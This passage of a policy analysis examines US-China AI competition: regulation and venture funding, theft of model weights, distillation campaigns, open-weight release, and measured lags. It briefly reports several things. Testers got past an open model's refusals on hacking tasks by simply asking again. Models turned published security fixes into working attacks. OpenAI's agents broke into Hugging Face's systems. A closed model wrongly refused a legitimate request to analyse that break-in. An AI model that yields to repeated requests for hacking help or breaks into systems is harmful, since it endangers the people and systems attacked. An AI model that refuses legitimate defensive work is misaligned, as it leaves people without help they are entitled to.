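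The experiment is good evidence that news of regulation can change plans at companies that *use* AI. If managers bought less AI software because of rules on its use, developers would earn less and might eventually do less research. A law that only requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework gives a hospital or a bank much less reason to hesitate. The managers also answered right after reading about a rule, and nobody checked what their companies later bought.

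### Why Europe attracts less money

The GDPR appears to explain little of the gap in venture capital between Europe and the United States, though people often cite Europe's lack of AI giants as a warning about regulation. According to Jia and colleagues, venture capital averaged 0.7% of GDP a year in the United States over roughly the past decade, but only 0.2% in the EU. ITIF puts the difference from 2015 to 2024 at $1.21 trillion, or about $121 billion a year. The $1.6 billion a year in lost investment that Jia and colleagues attribute to the GDPR is a little over 1% of that. Even if the GDPR had cut all European venture investment by ITIF's figure of 26%, reversing the loss would raise that investment only from 0.2% of GDP to about 0.27%.

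The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2025, 34% of the United States' €1.33 trillion in venture funding went to AI, compared with 18% of Europe's €252 billion. That is about €452 billion against €45 billion, a ratio of ten to one. The United States had 5.3 times as much venture capital overall and put 1.9 times as large a share of it into AI. If Europe had also put 34% of its venture funding into AI, it would have invested €86 billion, and the United States would still have invested more than five times as much.

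AI rules can't easily explain the larger part, because it includes money for biotechnology, energy and other sectors. They might explain some of the difference in AI's share. But AI's share in Europe was rising while the AI Act took shape, and it had reached 27% by the time the Commission published its figures. In the first half of 2025, it was still below the worldwide share of nearly 50%. One reason may be that so much AI money goes to a few frontier developers, most of which are American.

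The supply of large funds is a more convincing explanation. A developer of frontier models needs billions, and Jia and colleagues count only 11 venture funds of more than $1 billion in the EU, compared with 137 in the United States. European investors provide most of the money for the EU's AI start-ups in rounds below €10 million, but only 26% in rounds above €25 million, where most comes from the United States and Britain. Established European companies could fill some of the gap, but they supply 25% of the venture capital invested in the EU and only 15% of the capital invested in AI.

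Company size and energy prices also matter. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) notes that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European. Companies of that size can fund frontier research from the profits of an older business, as Google does. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This is a heavy burden for companies that train large models, but it would have little effect on a small software start-up.

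These explanations don't rule out regulation as a cause, and they may interact with it. Europe has few large funds of its own, so it depends on American investors for big funding rounds, and the GDPR deterred American investors most. Draghi blames several causes, including regulation. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he has said that the GDPR raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones, and he has called for a suspension of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, instead emphasizes the need for Europe to invest more and build its own digital infrastructure. She warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a maker of international norms.

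Venture totals are also unreliable evidence for any of these views, because a few deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also reports that computing infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025 on one count, but 28% when only the EU's 27 members are included. A single funding round can make a continent appear to be catching up or falling behind. The number of deals is steadier, but it gives a seed round the same weight as a billion-dollar one.

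### The missing evidence on frontier developers

The EU has since postponed the part of the AI Act that critics disliked most. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026 to move many high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. That change is now law. Many companies welcomed the extra time, according to Funcas, but others worried about how long they would wait for clear, final standards.

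Economists could now use the postponement to test how the rules affect investment, by comparing funding for start-ups with high-risk products and for other AI start-ups, in Europe and America, before and after the delay. No one seems to have reported results yet. Even a large increase in funding would show only how much the rules on particular uses of AI had reduced investment, because the delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models.

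American state laws look like another natural experiment, since some states have acted and others haven't. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this approach to test whether, once a state's law on AI-generated campaign material was in force, candidates there used less such material than candidates elsewhere. The method suits that question because there are many candidates and each runs in a particular state.

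Neither condition holds for frontier laws. Very few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 covers the large American ones together. If the law slowed them all, there would be no similar company outside its reach to compare them with. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group because export controls limit their access to chips. Economists could try to copy the French study by comparing developers just above and just below the revenue threshold, but there are too few developers to do this.

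There also seems to be no study of how share prices or funding rounds responded to SB 53 or to the vetoed SB 1047. Such a study would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so the cost of testing a model would be too small to detect in the daily movement of their share prices. By the time of the veto, SB 1047 was also milder than the bill its opponents had first attacked. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic had helped secure amendments under which a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public.

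The big technology companies have increased their capital spending steeply since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This rules out the most extreme predictions, that a state safety law would cripple the industry. It does not show that the law cost nothing, because the companies might have spent 1% more without it, and a difference that small would be invisible in a boom of this size. Capital spending can also stay high even if the law delays new models, since much of the money goes on data centres that serve existing customers, and a company can buy chips at record speed while a finished model waits for a safety review.

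The European studies also don't show how regulation affects frontier AI development. They count venture deals, new companies, patents and approvals, mostly under privacy law or broad product rules, and the start-ups they cover rarely train frontier models. *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, interface's data brief on 24,468 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, finds that most of the European activity is in fields such as business software, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Regulation could deter investors in these fields without slowing frontier laboratories, or delay a frontier model by months without affecting the number of venture deals.

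Measuring the effect on frontier developers would require their research budgets, the hours their engineers spend on compliance, and the dates when models were ready and when they went into use. The companies hold all of this information. A developer that wanted to prove its case against a safety law could publish how many days each release had waited for a test or document the law required, though none of the three state laws obliges it to do so.

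## How capability leaves by theft and distillation

One reply to the competitiveness objection is that a lead in AI is short-lived because others can get a developer's capabilities without building them independently. Capabilities leak by several routes, and a follower gets something different from each. Developers open some routes themselves by publishing research or releasing weights, and they try to close others, such as theft, the loss of staff to rivals, and distillation.

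| Route | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A complete working copy of one model | Chips to run it, and the data, code and skill to build its successor |
| Stolen designs and code | Instructions for chips, data centres or training software | Engineers who can adapt them, suppliers and compute |
| Recruited staff | Knowledge of what works and what has already failed | Data, compute and colleagues |
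| Distillation | Part of a model's behaviour, mainly in the skills the follower asked about | A capable model of its own, and compute to train it further |

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep training it. This takes far fewer chips than building the model did. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that the Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would take up 3 terabytes and fit in the memory of 38 Nvidia H100 chips. Training DeepSeek's much smaller V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would keep the same 38 chips busy for more than eight years.

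Stolen weights don't include the training data, the training software or the record of failed experiments. A thief could use the stolen model as a starting point, or query it without limit to produce training data for another model. But to build a better one from scratch, the thief would still need most of what the original developer knew. The stolen copy would also fall behind as the developer released new versions.

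No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a rival stole its weights. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, but Meta was already giving the weights to approved researchers. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it. Under the three state laws, it would have to report a theft only if someone was hurt.

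In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker. They concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the following years.

Since then, AI has made weaker attackers more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and spies who used its Claude models to break into organisations between December 2025 and August 2026. One group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another case, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. A frontier developer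 probably guards its weights more closely than these victims guarded their data, but RAND's judgement of which attackers each security level would stop may now be too optimistic.

### The Google engineer's files

The best-documented theft of AI technology was of confidential files rather than a model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying the files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists what prosecutors said he took, including details of Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages.

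Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still working at Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to the US Department of Justice, he also applied to a Chinese talent programme and wrote that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

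In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

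The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

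There is little sign that the files helped anyone build anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge largely agreed, finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

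Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he overturned the espionage counts, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". The two descriptions are consistent if Ding was persistent in taking the files but bad at exploiting them.

Even a competent company might have struggled to use some of the files. A design for an advanced chip is of limited value without a factory that can mass-produce the chip, and the China specialist Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that mass production is China's main bottleneck in chips. Software for coordinating thousands of chips would have been easier to adapt, though Google wrote it for its own systems.

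The case therefore proves that an employee could copy a leading company's plans for a year, but not that a Chinese model got better as a result. It may also be unrepresentative, because courts only see the thieves who get caught, and a careful engineer who passed files to an established developer would be harder to detect.

Staff can legally take much of the same knowledge with them. An engineer who changes jobs isn't allowed to take documents but will remember which approaches failed, which can save a new employer months of expensive experiments. In 2017 the Chinese search company Baidu recruited Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, to run its AI work, though he left after a year. Chinese developers also have a large supply of researchers at home, and nobody seems to have measured how much they gain from hires like this.

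### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". The student's developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's answer becomes more probable given the same question.

A company that distils its own model can train the new model on the probabilities the original model gave to every possible token, which contain much more information than the answer alone. A rival that uses the model as an outside customer usually sees only the finished text, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

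The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A student model can then learn by trial and error, producing its own answers and adjusting to the grades.

A small amount of data can be useful for distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. The researchers assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

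Such a small number of examples can help only because the student model is already capable. A model gets its basic abilities from pretraining, which uses a great deal of compute to teach it to predict an enormous quantity of text. Distillation is mostly used in post-training, the later stage that improves the model's performance on particular tasks. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

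### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation of distillation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave little detail. It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to members of the House, according to poweredbyai.app's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of mining Claude*.

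Later that month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

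Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions. It cited IP addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. These claims are more specific than OpenAI's first charge, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

Sixteen million exchanges is a small dataset compared with those used for pretraining. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, while DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. The copied data could still matter, because post-training needs far less data than pretraining and good examples of difficult tasks are expensive to produce. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a model gained from them.

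The White House issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, which a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes as a response to the growing dispute within the American AI industry. In June, Anthropic complained to senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used thousands of fake accounts to extract 28 million responses from Claude (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

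By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times. That is about 12 times the February figure. But the September count includes more companies, and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting distillation, so the increase doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

That month, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. The summary of their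 charges describes companies questioning American models and collecting the answers, but includes no accusation that they stole weights.

The agencies add that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but it found no instruction in the government documents for companies to distil American models.

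Intelligence agencies may know things they can't publish, but their published reasoning for the word "core" is thin. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models.

Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

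They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That data may have cost little, since a billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $15,000. The larger omission is the research done before the final training run, both at DeepSeek and at the American companies whose models it allegedly copied.

### Denials and interests

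Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that when the US side raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In October, China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions over the Ding case. It said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets and credited long-term investment in research and independent innovation.

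Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The American agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Both claims could be partly true, since a company can redesign a model and then improve it with copied answers.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a company that ignores their terms has broken a contract. Ding's offence was different, and it is unsettled how far intellectual property law protects a model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on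 the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft.

The accusing companies have a commercial interest in these accusations. They compete with Chinese developers that charge much less, and would benefit if the government punished those rivals or customers came to distrust them. In its February post, Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported. It said that running these campaigns at scale takes advanced chips, and that China's progress makes export controls look less effective than they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, set the accusation beside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

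These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is some. The papers in Reuters' review show researchers at Alibaba and Chinese universities openly using OpenAI's models to train Chinese ones. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The papers support the claim that distillation is common in China, but they do not prove the specific charges, because publishing a method is quite different from running a secret campaign through fake accounts.

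### How much of China's progress is copied

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations by Chinese developers. He lists smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad as other likely causes.

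His examples mostly concern ways to do more with less compute. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek found a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to each other using less compute, and Z.AI adopted it. Moonshot built a model whose weights take up only four bits each. A company can't learn how to build such things by training on Claude's answers, since the answers don't reveal how Claude works inside.

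These innovations are good evidence against the view that Chinese developers only copy, but they don't show how much copying improved those developers' models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role across China's AI industry. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled data and one without, and compare them. The result would still depend on the model chosen, because a better base model may make better use of the same data.

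The American companies' defences provide a rough substitute for that test, because if Chinese developers depend on distillation, they should slow down when it becomes harder. The Business Times reported in late November that this had happened to Z.AI and Moonshot, according to people familiar with their work. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, the model with 3 trillion weights, that month. One of these people said that safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use.

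This is some of the best evidence that the dependence is real, but it comes from unnamed people, and new American limits on renting computing power abroad took effect on November 19. Z.AI also managed to release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Moonshot's move to other teacher models suggests that one company's openness can partly offset another's safeguards.

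Limits on computing power may do more damage than blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. No comparable estimate exists for losing access to American models' answers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that blocking distillation will have the quicker effect because it interferes with the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power will greatly affect the pretraining of new flagships.

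If Chan is right, how much China copied varies from release to release. Distilled data may account for much of the improvement when a company updates an existing model, but much less when it trains a larger one from scratch. A developer that relies heavily on distillation also risks neglecting its own research. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Alibaba's model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

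## Open release, and how far followers trail

Some developers publish their models' weights, which others try to keep secret. Rivals then have the same working copy they would get by stealing it, and they can query it, retrain it and build products on it, usually without breaking any rule. The best of these free models now come from China, and American companies use them.

### What release gives away

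A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Users can train away the model's refusals, and copies circulate on computers that nobody monitors. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats this permanence as a separate drawback of release.

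Some users won't need to retrain the model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. An open model can also do damage without being the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

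The developer also gives up revenue, since anyone with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that most Chinese developers release their best models openly and that the country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Open release is probably only part of the reason, because the Chinese companies are also smaller and short of chips.

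A follower that downloads open weights, like one that steals them, doesn't get the training data or the record of failed experiments, and it still needs hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, note that American companies make almost all of the chips that can run it. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

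Knowledge also spreads without the release of weights. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. A published method can be more useful than a published model, because the model goes out of date, while followers can apply the method to better models. Rivals can learn that an approach works even from a secretive release. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, four months later. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1.

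### Which way the models travel

American companies released many of the early open models. Meta's Llama series was the best known, and DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Nvidia publishes open models too, and the Hindustan Times reported that Meta released another open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Chinese developers could download all of these models.

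By then they had less to gain from doing so. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, while an Alibaba model released 11 days earlier scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so Alibaba's model may not have been better, but OpenAI's model offered little to a company that already had one as good. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026.

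Chinese developers have kept the top position among open models since then. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that the phone maker Xiaomi claimed its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had overtaken GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. In late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Competition is closer among small models. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, had just matched a small Alibaba model on the same index.

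Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) says American companies widely use Chinese open models. One such company is Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model misclassified the request as attempted hacking and refused, so Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

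Price is another attraction of open models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The saving is smaller against cheap American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, but up to 41% more expensive on the others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

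Researchers still mostly move from China to the United States, although people often cite Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, as evidence of an American brain drain. Yang took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google and Meta before returning to China. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments.

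### The dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3 made open release a political dispute. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. They considered restricting Chinese models, including by using emergency powers over commercial transactions and by banning the models from government systems.

Technology companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI joined within days. Counts of the signatories range from 25 to 179, perhaps because companies kept adding their names. The signatories argued that restrictions would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China. They also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, summarises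 the letter's case on safety: closed models can also fail or suffer break-ins, relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and open models let many researchers look for faults.

The argument about China is fairly strong. The leading open models are already Chinese, so if the United States stopped its own companies from releasing weights, people who wanted an open model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one. The safety argument is weaker because it relies on a comparison with open-source software, which programmers can read and then send users a corrected version. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights, and a developer can't make people replace a dangerous copy they want to keep.

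Many signatories would gain from wide use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with the open ones, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic opposes a blanket ban but wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security supports the tests but calls the distillation measures an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors.

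Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the United States to ban Chinese models, open or closed, and leave American open models alone. Under his plan, American businesses could not deal with Chinese AI companies, American cloud providers could not host Chinese models, and nobody could run those models on American chips. Individuals could still download the weights. He worries that Chinese models might write flawed code for American companies, and says there is evidence that they insert more vulnerabilities when the context suggests the work is for the US government.

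Current rules on frontier models mostly don't cover open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not seem to include them so far. Some of the best open models have also fallen below the compute thresholds in state laws. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of California's threshold. Kimi K3 is much larger and may come closer.

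### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a leader's model first performed as well as the follower's best model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. The closed frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level between those two releases, so Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind.

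The lag of any single model is very uncertain. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Averages are more reliable. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an open developer might need much longer than four months to reach the current frontier.

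AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

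CAISI (2026) compared the two countries' best public models in five areas, including mathematics, science and software engineering, and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On software tasks that CAISI kept private, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

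Kimi K3 briefly seemed to make these estimates obsolete. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, such as web page design, in tests by the evaluator Arena. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only two models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out a month earlier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

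Tests of hacking gave a very different result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. McGuire says the assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind, but the two institutes published no figure in months.

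The gap in general ability has reopened since then. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Part of the difference comes from new tests in the index, on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will reach up to nine months as the United States tightens its limits on chips and distillation.

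The table lists the main measurements, including an earlier general estimate from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and one by the browser maker Mozilla, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
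| December 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4–8 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and American models, five areas | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open models and American models | 4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
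| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 |
| About December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

As of early December 2026, a reasonable estimate is that China's public models lag by six to seven months. Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag by four months on average is half a year old, and Epoch doesn't seem to have published a newer general estimate.

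### Why the figures differ

Some of these studies compare open models with closed ones, and others compare China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results only while the best open models are also China's best models. That was true in spring 2026, when the open model Kimi K2.6 outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus on Epoch AI's index. But Alibaba has since kept the larger version of Qwen 4 closed. If other Chinese developers did the same with their best models, open models could fall further behind closed ones without China falling further behind the United States.

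The measured lag also depends on the date. Followers look closest to the leaders on the day they release a new model, then fall further behind until their next release, as happened after Kimi K3. Measuring only at major open releases will therefore tend to underestimate the average lag.

All the estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the leading American companies are not releasing their most advanced models publicly, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the public one. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and nobody outside can compare them. A safety rule that delayed American releases by two months would shrink the measured lead by about two months, even if American researchers had the new models all along and were as far ahead as before.

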